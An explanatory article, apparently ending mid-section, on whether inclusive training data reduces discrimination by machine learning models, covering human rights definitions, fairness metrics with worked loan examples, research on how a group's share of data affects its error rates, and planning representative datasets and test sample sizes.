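# Inclusive training data as a remedy for discrimination in machine learning

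## What discrimination by a trained model is, and why organisations turn to the data

In machine learning, a program works out a rule from examples, so nobody has to write the rule by hand. The examples are called the training data, and the resulting rule is called the model. Banks use models to screen loan applicants, employers use them to sort job applications, and US courts have used them to inform decisions about bail and parole. A model can make more mistakes about one group of people than about another, or give one group worse outcomes. A group here means people who share a characteristic such as sex, ethnicity, age, disability or language. A common response is to create an inclusive dataset by changing the training data so that it has enough good-quality examples of groups that were missing or scarce. Whether this makes the model fairer depends on where the unfairness came from.

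### How a model comes to treat groups unequally

Suppose a bank wants to use records of past borrowers to predict which applicants will repay a loan. Each record contains facts about the borrower, called features (income, credit history, address), and a label, which is the outcome the model is trained to predict, in this case whether the borrower repaid. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan on fairness in machine learning, describes how a learning algorithm uses such records. The algorithm computes a score from the features using an adjustable formula, measures how far the scores are from the labels, and adjusts the formula to reduce the total error. In the least squares method, the total error is the sum, over all examples, of (score − label)², where the label is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not. The ideal score is the share of people with the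 same features who repay. No bank has enough records to compute that share for every combination of features, so the algorithm approximates it.

The bank then sets a threshold and approves everyone whose score exceeds it. If a bad loan and a missed good loan cost the same, a threshold of one half gives the fewest errors. A bank that loses more on a default than it earns on a good loan will set the threshold higher. Before using the model, the bank checks it on test data, which are records kept out of the training.

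This procedure sums over examples regardless of whom they describe, so it can produce unequal results that nobody intended. This can happen when people are missing from the records. The World Economic Forum (2018) gave the example of rural loan applicants, whom a model could unfairly exclude if its data came from more urban populations. Misleading labels can also cause unequal results for people who are in the records. OpenGov Asia reports an example from the Forum's work, in which a hiring model can rate women as weaker candidates because employers used to promote fewer of them.

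A model can also discriminate because of the criterion it uses. Indonesia's ten top universities are all on Java and most of their students come from there, according to the World Economic Forum's *Here's how we teach machines to be fair*, so firms that train a model to screen applicants by education may shut out people from poorer islands such as Papua. Adding more Papuans to the training data would help much more if the labels recorded how well people did the job than if they recorded whom the firms had hired before. Erica Kochi of UNICEF, writing in Quartz, imagined an Indian mortgage model whose engineer gives income more weight than punctual repayment. The model would rank women below men even where the women repay more reliably.

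Deleting the sensitive attribute, the recorded characteristic (sex, say) that defines the group, rarely prevents discrimination. Many other features correlate slightly with sex; the textbook chapter mentions visits to the website Pinterest. One such feature is weak evidence of a person's sex, but a browsing history contains many of them, and together they identify it quite accurately. After the deletion, a model that had used the attribute will usually produce nearly the same scores from the remaining features.

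### The legal definition

Human rights law defines discrimination broadly enough to cover these cases. Amnesty International and the digital rights group Access Now published the Toronto Declaration, *Protecting the right to equality and non-discrimination in machine learning systems*, on 16 May 2018. The Declaration quotes the definition from the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 18* (1989). The Committee oversees the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which forbids discrimination without defining it, so the Committee adapted the wording of two other treaties, on racial discrimination and on discrimination against women.

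The definition has three parts. There must be a "distinction, exclusion, restriction or preference". It must rest on a ground such as race, sex, language, religion, social origin or "other status", which leaves the list open. And it must have the "purpose or effect" of nullifying or impairing people's enjoyment of their rights on an equal footing. The word "or" matters most for machine learning, because it means an unintended effect is enough. A bank can discriminate against rural applicants under this definition through what its model does, even if it never meant to turn them away and its engineers never thought about them.

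Lawyers separate direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably for a reason connected with a prohibited ground. Sinha's *How To Make Machine Learning More Human* raises the possibility of an employer using a model to filter out women likely to become pregnant, which would be direct discrimination. Indirect discrimination means applying a rule that looks neutral but puts a group at a disproportionate disadvantage, as the education criterion may do to Papuans. The Toronto Declaration tells companies to look for both. Most of the accidental cases above are indirect, so they are hard to find by reading a model's list of inputs, and somebody has to compare outcomes across groups.

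A difference in outcomes does not by itself establish discrimination. The UN Human Rights Committee held that equal footing does not mean identical treatment in every instance, and that treating people differently is not discrimination if the criteria are reasonable and objective and the aim is legitimate under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. It added that states must sometimes give a disadvantaged group temporary preferential treatment. Collecting extra data from one group also treats people differently, but on this reasoning it is defensible where it corrects a real disadvantage. The Covenant binds states, while companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, which is weaker than a legal duty. Companies' binding duties come mostly from national and EU law.

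### Two documents of 2018

The World Economic Forum's *How to Prevent Discriminatory Outcomes in Machine Learning* (2018) appeared two months before the Toronto Declaration. The Forum's Global Future Council on Human Rights, a group of experts from universities, civil society and industry, wrote it for businesses because it believed that regulation tends to lag behind technology. The paper sets out four principles: active inclusion, fairness, right to understanding, and access to redress.

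In OpenGov Asia's summary, active inclusion asks developers to seek diverse input, especially on the norms and values of the populations that a system's output affects. This has less to do with datasets than the name suggests. Sinha reports that the principle also requires individuals to consent before a system uses sensitive variables or their personal data to make decisions about them. The World Economic Forum's *Why embracing human rights will ensure AI works for all* (2018) describes the principle more broadly: developers should consider whom a system will affect, a diagnostic system should allow for differences between populations and age groups, and development teams should be diverse.

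Under the fairness principle, developers should choose the definition of fairness that suits their application and build and evaluate the system around it. The right to understanding requires companies to disclose when a model is used in decisions about people's rights, and to give explanations that users can follow and a competent human authority can review. Access to redress requires a visible way for people to challenge discriminatory results and a prompt process for correcting them.

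The white paper discusses data mainly to explain how discrimination arises. Training data may leave out people who generate little of it, such as the rural poor, and people who have declined to share it. The paper proposes common standards for judging whether a dataset is adequate. But it also names five ways discrimination can enter when the data is good: a wrong choice of model, features that discriminate inadvertently, missing human oversight, systems too unpredictable or inscrutable to check, and intentional discrimination. Sinha retells one of the paper's cases, which shows what oversight can catch. The University of Pittsburgh Medical Center trained a model to find pneumonia patients at low risk of complications. The model recommended sending asthma patients home, because few of them had developed complications in the past. Doctors knew this was because they routinely put such patients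 in intensive care. The records were accurate, and more of the same records would have reinforced the mistake.

The white paper and the Toronto Declaration both present their advice as part of human rights due diligence, the continuing process by which a company checks that it neither causes nor contributes to human rights abuses. The idea comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *New report outlines recommendations on integrating human rights into machine learning* (2018) quotes the white paper's three steps: identify risks, act to prevent and mitigate them, and be transparent about both. The Toronto Declaration has the same three steps, with more detailed and demanding requirements.

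Under the first step, the declaration lists "incomplete or unrepresentative data" among the common risks, along with data that represents historic or systemic bias and goals with self-fulfilling measures of success that reinforce inequality. Companies should map these risks in consultation with affected groups, equality organisations and independent experts. Under the second step, they should correct for discrimination in the model's design and the choice of training data, submit high-risk systems to outside audit, and keep monitoring after release. They should not deploy a system in a context where the risk of discrimination is too high or impossible to mitigate. Under the third step, they should publish the risks they found and how they responded, in some cases with samples of the training data.

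The drafters wanted governments to include potentially affected groups "as actors with decision-making power" in design, testing and review, but asked companies only to consult them. They were also wary of data collection as a remedy, noting that it poses particular difficulty for some groups and calls for extra protection.

In this literature, "inclusion" can therefore mean either that people are present in the data or that they take part in designing the system. Partnership on AI's *Making AI Inclusive* uses the word in the second sense, for bringing in the insights of users and of the people a technology affects. A company can buy photographs of people from an under-represented group without consulting any of them, or it can consult disabled users and still train on data in which they barely appear.

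Organisations turn to the data largely because people usually blame it for the discrimination. The World Economic Forum's *How are today’s biggest tech trends affecting our human rights?* (2017) named inadequate data and biased or error-ridden data as the biggest sources of data-related discrimination. Onuh (2025), in *AI in healthcare risks could exclude 5 billion people*, gave the same explanation for healthcare AI, writing that developers train most of these systems on data from high-income countries. Working on the data is probably also attractive because a company can count the examples from each group and collect more without changing the purpose of its product. Consultation is riskier for the company, since the people it consults may ask it to drop the product.

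### Measuring unequal treatment

An organisation needs a measure to know whether new data has helped, but the measures in common use can give conflicting results for the same model. In an invented example, a bank's model scores each applicant as high (a 90% chance of repaying) or low (a 40% chance), and the bank approves everyone with a high score. Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants. The table also shows whether the people the bank refused would have repaid, which no real bank can observe.

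| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 720 | 360 |
| Approved, would default | 80 | 40 |
| Refused, would repay | 80 | 240 |
| Refused, would default | 120 | 360 |
| All applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The base rate is how often the predicted outcome occurs in a group. Here the outcome is repayment, and the base rate is 80% in A and 60% in B. The other quantities can be calculated from the counts.

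- The selection rate is the share of all applicants whom the bank approves. It is 80% in A and 40% in B.
- The false positive rate is the share of approvals among people who would default. In A it is 80 of 200, or 40%, and in B 40 of 400, or 10%.
- The false negative rate is the share of refusals among people who would repay. In A it is 80 of 800, or 10%, and in B 240 of 600, or 40%.
- Calibration means that a score matches the actual frequency of the outcome among the people who receive it. In both groups 90% of high scorers and 40% of low scorers would repay, so the model is calibrated for each.

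The bank can truthfully say that a score means the same thing for every borrower, but the model is still four times as likely to refuse a reliable borrower in group B as an equally reliable one in group A.

Two fairness criteria use these quantities. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates across groups. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) describes it as a stronger version of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "four-fifths rule", under which the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group must be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Here group B's rate is half of group A's, so the model would fail even the weaker rule. Equalised odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups, and the model fails this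 criterion too.

The bank could satisfy either criterion by changing whom it approves. For demographic parity, it could approve 600 people from each group, choosing at random among applicants with the same score. It would approve 600 of the 800 high scorers in A, and all 400 high scorers plus 200 low scorers in B. For equalised odds, it could approve 615 high scorers in A, and all 400 high scorers plus 138 low scorers in B. These are the expected results, rounded, with group A's figure first.

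| Rule | Selection rate | False positive rate | False negative rate | Share of approved who repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve all high scorers | 80% / 40% | 40% / 10% | 10% / 40% | 90% / 90% |
| Demographic parity | 60% / 60% | 30% / 40% | 33% / 27% | 90% / 73% |
| Equalised odds | 62% / 54% | 31% / 31% | 31% / 31% | 90% / 77% |

Each rule equalises one measure across groups but leaves another unequal. The last column shows a predictive value. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML* (2018) treats parity in predictive values as a weaker form of calibration, and neither corrected rule preserves it. Both corrected rules also cost the bank money, because defaults rise from 120 to 220 under demographic parity and to about 184 under equalised odds. The conflict between measures extends beyond this example, because when base rates differ, no imperfect model can be calibrated and also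 have equal false positive and false negative rates across groups.

Hardt, Price and Srebro preferred equalised odds partly because a perfect model always satisfies it. A perfect model would approve 800 people in group A and 600 in group B, with no errors in either, but would violate demographic parity. Their argument assumes that the labels are the right standard for judging a model. Someone who thinks past discrimination caused group B's lower repayment rate has a reason to prefer demographic parity, and the arithmetic doesn't refute that reason.

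More training examples from group B would do little for this bank if the scores already make the best use of the recorded features. In group B, 600 people share the low score, although 240 of them would repay. To tell those 240 from the rest, the bank needs another fact about each applicant, such as a history of paying rent on time. Extra examples help more when a group's scores are wrong because the algorithm had too few examples from that group to learn from.

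## How a group's share of the training data affects errors for that group

Because a learning algorithm reduces total error, a group with few records in the training data has little influence on the model. Suppose a bank has records of 9,500 urban borrowers and 500 farmers, and that irregular income is a warning sign for urban borrowers but normal for farmers. If the model has only one weight for irregular income, the algorithm will set it to suit the urban borrowers, because a small improvement for each of them outweighs a large loss for each of the 500 farmers. A more flexible model could treat farmers' income differently, but the algorithm would have to learn how from only 500 records, and a few unusual farmers could distort the result.

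Both formulas make more errors for rural applicants, but adding rural records has a different effect on each. With the single weight, the extra records make the formula more accurate for rural applicants and less accurate for city applicants. With the flexible formula, they improve accuracy for rural applicants and barely reduce it for city applicants.

### Bias, variance and noise

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) separates these causes by splitting a group's error rate into three parts. If the bank trained many models, each on a different random training set of the same size, the main prediction for an applicant would be the one most of the models made. The optimal prediction is the best possible guess from the applicant's recorded features.

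- Noise is the error of the optimal prediction. It exists because people with identical records can have different outcomes.
- Bias is the error that arises when the main prediction differs from the optimal one. The word is a statistical term here and has nothing to do with prejudice.
- Variance is the error that arises when a single model differs from the main prediction. It reflects how far the answer depends on which examples happened to be in the training set.

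A group's expected error is the sum of the three, and the expected gap between groups 0 and 1 is

gap = |(noise₀ − noise₁) + (bias₀ − bias₁) + (variance₀ − variance₁)|.

For yes-or-no predictions, the terms are weighted, because a model that disagrees with the majority answer is right when that answer is wrong. Differences between two groups' terms can also cancel out, so the groups may have equal error rates for different reasons.

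Each part has its own remedy. More examples from a group reduce its variance. Reducing bias requires a more flexible model, such as one that can weigh irregular income differently for different groups. Neither more examples nor a more flexible model reduces noise, so the organisation has to measure something new about each person. The bank in the earlier example had a noise problem because its records did not distinguish reliable low scorers from other low scorers. Chen and colleagues proved that when noise differs between groups, the expected gap in error between them can be closed only by adding new information or by making predictions for some people less accurate than they could be. They argue that most methods of enforcing fairness do the latter.

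An organisation can estimate variance by retraining its model on random samples of its own data. Bias and noise are much harder to tell apart when there are many features. Chen and colleagues therefore also plotted learning curves, which show each group's error as the training set grows. More data should help if the curves are still falling and getting closer together, but a gap that remains after they flatten needs another remedy.

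Chen and colleagues also studied a model that used US census records of 32,561 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. It missed 45% of the women who did and 39% of the men. The gap between these false negative rates shrank by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, and extrapolating the fitted curves gave a gap of about 4 percentage points with unlimited data. For false positives, the curves levelled off at a gap of about 8 points, roughly the same as the existing gap. The false negative gap was wider among managers and executives, where the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men, than in other occupations, where it missed 54% and 46%. Chen and colleagues suggested recording managerial jobs in finer categories, which is a remedy for noise.

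A smaller share of the data did not always mean a higher error. In a second test, a model predicted deaths from the clinical notes of 25,879 intensive-care patients. Hispanic patients had the lowest error of the five ethnic groups, although they made up only 3.4% of the patients and White patients made up 71%. In a third test, a model predicted ratings from the text of book reviews. The error was higher for books by women (a mean squared error of 0.36, against 0.22 for books by men), and the curves suggested that collecting more reviews of women's books could eliminate the gap.

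Such projections extrapolate beyond the data, and Chen and colleagues warn that the level at which a curve flattens is hard to estimate. They also set aside biased labels. If the labels for one group are wrong, training on more examples makes the model reproduce the wrong answers more consistently.

### A scaling law for groups

Chen and colleagues' curves track each group's own sample size. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, added the help that a group gets from everyone else's examples. They proposed that the loss for group g, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are for it, follows

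loss ≈ σ²/n_g^p + τ²/n^q + δ

where n_g is the number of training examples from the group, n is the total number, and researchers estimate the remaining values by experiment. The first term covers what the model can learn only from the group's own examples, and the second what it can learn from anybody's. The third, δ, is a floor that no amount of data will lower. One of their illustrations is a linear model in which two groups share every weight but start from different baselines. Every example helps to estimate the shared weights, but only a group's own examples help to estimate its baseline.

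A simplified version leaves out the second term and sets loss = 0.05 + 4/√n, where n is now the size of the group's own sample. The loss is 0.25 with 400 examples, 0.15 with 1,600, and 0.10 with 6,400. Each fourfold increase in n halves the part of the loss above the 0.05 floor, so the first 1,200 extra examples cut the loss by 0.10 and the next 4,800 cut it by only 0.05.

This flattening is the statistical reason to give small groups more than their population share. Suppose a company will collect 10,000 examples from a population in which group B makes up 10%, and both groups follow the simplified curve. The company could match the population's make-up (a representative dataset), collect equal numbers from each group (a balanced dataset), or choose something in between.

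| Examples from B / A | Loss for B | Loss for A | Average over the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 / 9,000 (representative) | 0.176 | 0.092 | 0.101 |
| 1,880 / 8,120 (lowest average) | 0.142 | 0.094 | 0.099 |
| 5,000 / 5,000 (balanced) | 0.107 | 0.107 | 0.107 |

Even a company that cares only about average accuracy should nearly double group B's share of the training data. Rolf and colleagues proved more generally that, if the constants are the same for every group, the mix with the lowest average loss gives any group with less than an equal share of the population at least its population share of the data. The average loss is also a poor guide to B's loss, since it changes by less than 0.01 across the table's three mixes while B's loss falls by 0.07.

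Real data followed the same broad pattern. Rolf and colleagues varied the groups' shares of the training data in five datasets while keeping the total amount fixed. They found that the average loss changed little across the middle of the range, while the losses for individual groups could change a lot. But the average loss rose near the extremes, for example when patients aged 55 and over made up less than about 20% of the training data for a model that classified skin lesions.

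However, the fitted constants differed widely between datasets. In a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, which the model classified as travelling by air or by land, the exponent p was close to one half, as in the simplified curve, and pictures from the other group did almost nothing to reduce a group's error. In the three datasets without images (book reviews, online courses and census incomes), the total number of examples affected a group's error more than the number from that group. For women in the census data, the first term added less than one percentage point of error at any sample size.

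Rolf and colleagues simulated fitting the curve on a small pilot sample, with 2,500 book reviews from each of two genres, and using it to choose the mix for a larger collection. Averaged over ten trials, the mixes they calculated gave a lower loss for the worse-served genre than representative or balanced sampling did. But a single estimate was too unstable to justify planning an expensive collection around it. For a new collection of 40,000 reviews, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82%, depending on which reviews were in the pilot.

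Extra examples can also make a model worse, which the formula does not allow for. The skin dataset combined several studies, and the largest of them contained only benign lesions. Rolf and colleagues left that study out, which removed 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and the model became better at ranking malignant lesions above benign ones in the other studies (a score of 0.905 instead of 0.890, where 1 is perfect). *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (Tan, Shen and Chen, 2026) likewise found that raising a patient group's share with records from other hospitals did not reliably improve accuracy for that group.

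### Why some groups gain from a larger share and others do not

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, looked for a way to predict which groups would benefit. They trained a model on a random part of a dataset, then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 11 datasets of equal size. One group's share of these datasets ranged from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points, and the other group made up the rest. They did this for every attribute that divided the data into two groups, and trained nine models at each share.

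The four tasks were telling even from odd handwritten digits, detecting fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, detecting malignant skin lesions, and detecting toxic online comments. Some attributes were demographic, such as sex and age, and others were technical, such as whether a portable or a fixed scanner took the X-ray. For the comments, a group consisted of comments that mentioned a subject such as religion, regardless of who wrote them.

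Alloula and colleagues measured how sensitive each group's accuracy was to its share of the fine-tuning data by fitting a straight line to accuracy as that share rose. A slope of 0.10 means that a group's accuracy is about ten percentage points higher when all the fine-tuning data comes from that group than when none does. The slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14 on the three real-world tasks. The table gives selected results from the experiments that retrained the whole model, averaged over the two groups in each pair.

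| Data | Attribute | Accuracy slope |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Frontal or side view | 0.034 |
| | Portable or fixed scanner | 0.026 |
| | Age | 0.009 |
| | Sex | 0.004 |
| | White or non-white | −0.003 |
| | Random split | 0.000 |
| Skin images | Source of the image | 0.129 |
| | Place on the body | 0.082 |
| | Sex | 0.058 |
| | Age | 0.049 |
| | Random split | −0.010 |
| Comments | Mention of sexual orientation | 0.094 |
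| | Mention of race | 0.037 |
| | Mention of gender | 0.023 |
| | Random split | 0.008 |

In the chest X-rays, the slopes for sex, race and age are no larger than those for the random splits, which arise by chance. Sex and age did matter for skin images, where the fine-tuning sets were also much smaller (about 3,200 images, against 22,000 X-rays). When Alloula and colleagues retrained only the model's last layer, no accuracy slope exceeded about 0.02.

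They then tested three common beliefs about which groups benefit: those that were scarce in the first round of training, those for which the model started out less accurate, and those with a lopsided mix of labels. None held in all three real-world datasets. Scarcity did not correlate significantly with sensitivity in any of them. Starting accuracy correlated with sensitivity for chest X-rays and very strongly for comments, but not for skin images. The mix of labels correlated with it only for comments. These beliefs may therefore hold for a particular dataset, but an organisation cannot assume so in advance.

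Alloula and colleagues' own explanation, the latent separation hypothesis, is that a group's share of the training data matters more when the model represents that group differently from others. A neural network converts each input into a list of numbers, called its representation (1,024 numbers in their chest X-ray model), and the last layer computes the answer from that list. Suppose that men's and women's X-rays with fluid have similar representations, and that their X-rays without fluid do too. A boundary between fluid and no fluid that the last layer learns from men will then also work for women, so adding women's X-rays helps little more than adding men's would. If frontal and side views have quite different representations, a boundary learned from one view may fail on the other, so the model needs examples of both.

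Alloula and colleagues grouped the digits in two ways, by colouring them red or green and by separating those under five from the rest. Colour is irrelevant to whether a digit is even, and red and green digits had similar representations. A model fine-tuned on one colour did about as well on the other. The representations of low and high digits were about twice as far apart, and accuracy on either set dropped sharply when the fine-tuning data left it out. All these groups had started with equal numbers, equal accuracy and equal proportions of even digits, so none of the three common beliefs could explain the difference.

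A theorem supports part of the hypothesis. It measures separation by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two groups give to any set of representations. The distance is 0 if the groups are distributed identically and 1 if they do not overlap at all. Alloula and colleagues compare groups within each label, for example women with fluid against men with fluid. If the distance is at most ε for both labels, then for two models fine-tuned on different group shares,

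difference in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + difference in overall accuracy.

If the distance is 0.05 and the overall accuracies differ by 0.002, changing the groups' shares of the training data can change a group's accuracy by at most about 0.10. The proof assumes that the classifier has two possible outputs, that only its last layer changes while the representation stays fixed, and that both models are tested on the same population.

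The theorem guarantees that groups that lie close together are not very sensitive to their shares, but groups that lie far apart may or may not be. The bound is also loose. It was between 0 and 0.25 for most X-ray and comment groups, far above the changes that occurred, and it exceeded 0.5 for skin images. The experiments measured the distance separately for each number in the list and averaged the results, whereas the theorem concerns the whole list. Two groups can be alike on each number and still differ in how the numbers combine, so a small measured distance is evidence of low sensitivity but does not guarantee it.

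Experiments provide better support for the hypothesis. In all three real-world datasets, groups whose representations were further apart were more sensitive to their share of the data. The relationship held when Alloula and colleagues retrained the whole model or trained one from scratch, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.93. To test whether separation causes this sensitivity, they added a penalty during the first round of training that pushed the groups' representations together, for five attributes of the chest X-rays. Separation fell by 13% and the average accuracy slope fell from 0.010 to zero. However, overall accuracy also fell from 79% to 74%, so the flat slope may partly reflect a worse model, and the original slope was already small.

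An organisation can use the idea before it collects data, by passing a sample of labelled examples through an existing model and measuring how far apart the groups lie. Alloula and colleagues tried this with two large radiology models that others had built from more than a million images. In both, the technical attributes separated the X-rays more than the demographic ones did. As they predicted, balancing the fine-tuning data by view or scanner type raised average group accuracy by about three percentage points, while balancing it by sex or race had almost no effect.

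The check is least reliable for the groups that most need it, because small samples make the measured distance too large, although this error at least tends to lead to more data collection. Coarse categories are a more serious weakness. A model may be insensitive to the split between white and non-white patients and still do badly for one ethnic group within the non-white category. The experiments also replaced one group's examples with another's while keeping the total fixed, so they do not show what happens when a company adds new examples and keeps the old ones. Alloula and colleagues warn that people could misuse the finding to avoid paying for data from marginalised groups.

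### Leaving a group out

In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) deleted 20%, 80% or all of a disadvantaged group's training examples from seven datasets, without replacing them. They kept the group in the test data and repeated each run ten times. They measured the gap in true positive rates, which is the share of actual positives the model correctly identifies in the advantaged group minus the same share in the disadvantaged group. The table gives the results for logistic regression, a simple model that assigns one weight to each feature, and for neural networks on the two sets of medical images.

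| Prediction | Group removed | Gap, nobody removed | Gap, 80% removed | Gap, all removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Women | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Income | Unmarried people | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Reoffending | African Americans | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Violent crime rate | Not white | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Employment | Not white | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Credit risk | Aged 25 or under | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
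| Chest disease | Women | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Skin disease | Dark skin | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Removing the whole group from the training data widened the gap significantly in two of the eight cases, both involving women. Removing unmarried people narrowed the gap. Several large gaps existed even when no one had been removed, so more examples of the same kind are unlikely to close them.

The income rows use the same census data as Chen et al. and Rolf et al., and the three results are consistent. Enlarging the whole training set narrowed the gap between women and men, the number of women in it accounted for very little of the error for women, and a model trained on a fifth of the women did almost as well as one trained on all of them. It seems that the model needs some data on women but that adding more helps little.

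The study is weaker evidence for models other than logistic regression, which has few weights to estimate and therefore little variance for extra examples to reduce. Some results also varied too much between runs to show a moderate effect. For credit risk, the gap of 0.07 had a standard deviation of 0.13. *Is Underrepresentation Overemphasized?*, a short version of the study for the Italian conference Ital-IA 2025, advises organisations to prioritise well-labelled data from disadvantaged groups for testing. This is sensible when a group has few examples, since a company that uses all of them for training cannot tell how well its model works for that group.

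### Mixes other than equal numbers

A group's share of the examples with each label can also affect errors for that group. In a standard test, a model must tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most of the training photographs show waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. The model can score well by relying on the background, but it then fails on a waterbird standing in a field. The usual remedy is to balance all four combinations of bird and background. A company that checked only each group's share of the whole dataset would miss this problem, because a dataset with as many women as men can still teach a model to prefer men if most of the successful applicants in it are men.

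In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether training data needs equal numbers from each group to work well. They trained models on 343 mixes of the four combinations in each of four datasets, covering birds, cars, celebrity faces and online comments. Many uneven mixes matched the balanced one, and some beat it. Their mathematical model, which treats features as bell-shaped distributions, gave similar results. In one calculation, the balanced mix had an average accuracy of 0.921 across the four combinations, and a tenth of all the mixes scored above 0.918.

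Pan and colleagues used the same model to derive a rule for improving an uneven dataset. The rule uses estimates of how easily the model can distinguish each attribute to calculate which change in the mix would raise average accuracy fastest, and that change often moves the mix away from equal numbers. The rule outperformed simple balancing from three starting mixes in all four datasets. The researchers had picked those mixes because their theory predicted a large difference there, so the result does not show how often the rule would help an ordinary project. The rule is designed to raise average accuracy across the combinations. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination the model handles worst, also improved in their experiments, but they have not proved that it always will.

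## Planning, collecting and documenting an inclusive dataset

An organisation should decide which groups to count, and which population to compare them with, before it collects any data. It cannot adjust a group's share of the dataset until it has made those decisions, and a person's age or ethnicity is hard to recover later from an anonymous record.

### Naming the population and the groups

*Data Fit for Health Equity* (Laws and Cockburn, 2025) gives the example of a health service that wants a model to warn staff when a pregnant woman is becoming seriously ill. The planners start with the intended use population, which is everyone for whom the supplier intends staff to use the model. Here that is all the pregnant women in the service's area. Some of these women have trouble getting care and leave few records or none. A dataset could therefore match the service's existing records exactly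 and still misrepresent the women the model will serve.

The planners then choose the groups. STANDING Together, an international project, published its recommendations for health datasets in Alderman, Palmer and colleagues' *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (2024). The project asks developers to consider people who share attributes known or suspected to be linked to unequal health outcomes in the setting where staff will use the model. For the maternity model, that means finding out which women in the country suffer more complications. The recommendations contain no fixed list of ethnic groups, because categories that make sense in one country may not in another. A group can also combine attributes, such as age and ethnicity. Alderman and colleagues warn that curators, the people who build a dataset, can make a group disappear by filing its members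 under "other" or by deleting patients who do not fit one of two genders.

Many curators never define what they are trying to include. *Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It* (Zhao, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 135 image and text datasets, published up to September 2022, whose creators presented them as more diverse. Only 53% came with an explicit reason for needing diverse data. Different creators used "diversity" to mean variety in ethnicity, weather, styles of dress, verbs or the personalities of the people who labelled the data.

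Curators are vague about diversity partly because they treat its meaning as self-evident. Some also assume that size brings diversity: the creators of JHU-Crowd, a set of photographs of crowds, argued that having so many images made it more varied. Researchers also get more credit for new models than for data. The dataset was the main contribution of only 40 of the 135 papers reviewed, and the others had little room to describe how they collected theirs. For nearly half the datasets, the creators reported how well a new model performed on the data. This is weak evidence of diversity, since a model can score well by learning a shortcut, as with the waterbirds. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) notes that papers still do not always make clear which definition of diversity they use.

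Zhao and colleagues recommend a procedure from the social sciences, in which curators define the quality they want in a dataset, choose something observable that indicates it, and check that the indicator works. The curators of Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects, defined diversity geographically and employed photographers in 63 countries, so anyone can check their claim of diversity. Even a clear indicator can mislead. Meta used place names in captions to infer where the photographs in its Segment Anything dataset came from, but "Georgia" can mean a country or a US state.

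"Representative" and "diverse" also need different measures. To check whether a dataset is representative, a curator divides each group's share of the data by its share of the population. A ratio of 1 means the two shares match. One measure of diversity is the Gini index, the chance that two examples drawn at random come from different groups, which is calculated as 1 minus the sum of the squared group shares. In a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B, a representative dataset has a Gini index of 0.18 and a balanced one has 0.50. Making this representative dataset more diverse makes it less representative, so a curator who claims both should explain how.

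### How many people a test needs

For training data, the best mix depends on how much each group gains from extra examples. For test data, it depends on how precisely the organisation wants to measure each group's errors. Suppose the maternity model misses 5% of emergencies in one group and 10% in another. The number of people each group needs for a test to detect the difference is approximately

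n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which is the chance of a false alarm when the groups do not really differ. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With rates of 0.05 and 0.10, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 people per group.

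That is manageable for two groups. But if the planners divide people by two sexes, three age bands and six ethnic groups, they have 36 intersectional groups and need about 15,500 people. Other reasonable requirements raise the number further.

| What the test has to detect | People per group | People in 36 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 5% against 10% | 430 | 15,500 |
| 5% against 10%, corrected for 35 comparisons | 890 | 32,000 |
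| 1% against 2% | 2,300 | 83,000 |
| 5% against 10%, when only a tenth of people count | 4,300 | 155,000 |

The correction in the table's second row matters when an organisation compares 35 groups with one reference group. At the 5% level, it should expect one or two comparisons to show a significant difference by chance, even if the model treats everyone alike, so it needs a stricter threshold and more people. The last row applies to false negatives, which can be measured only in women who have an emergency. If one woman in ten has one, the test needs ten times as many women. Extra photographs or records of the same person do not help much, since a model that fails on someone once will probably fail on them again.

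A representative sample is an expensive way to include enough people from small groups. If the smallest group makes up 0.5% of the population, a random sample would need about 86,000 people to include 430 of its members. Organisations therefore usually do better to set a quota for each group and correct the average error rate afterwards. For example, if a model makes errors on 5% of group A and 10% of group B, a test with equal numbers from each group gives an average of 7.5%. If group A is 90% of the population and group B is 10%, weighting the results by those shares gives the true figure of 5.5%. An organisation that cannot afford the quotas can merge groups or settle for detecting only larger gaps in error rates, but it should state the smallest gap its test could have found.

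### Recruiting people

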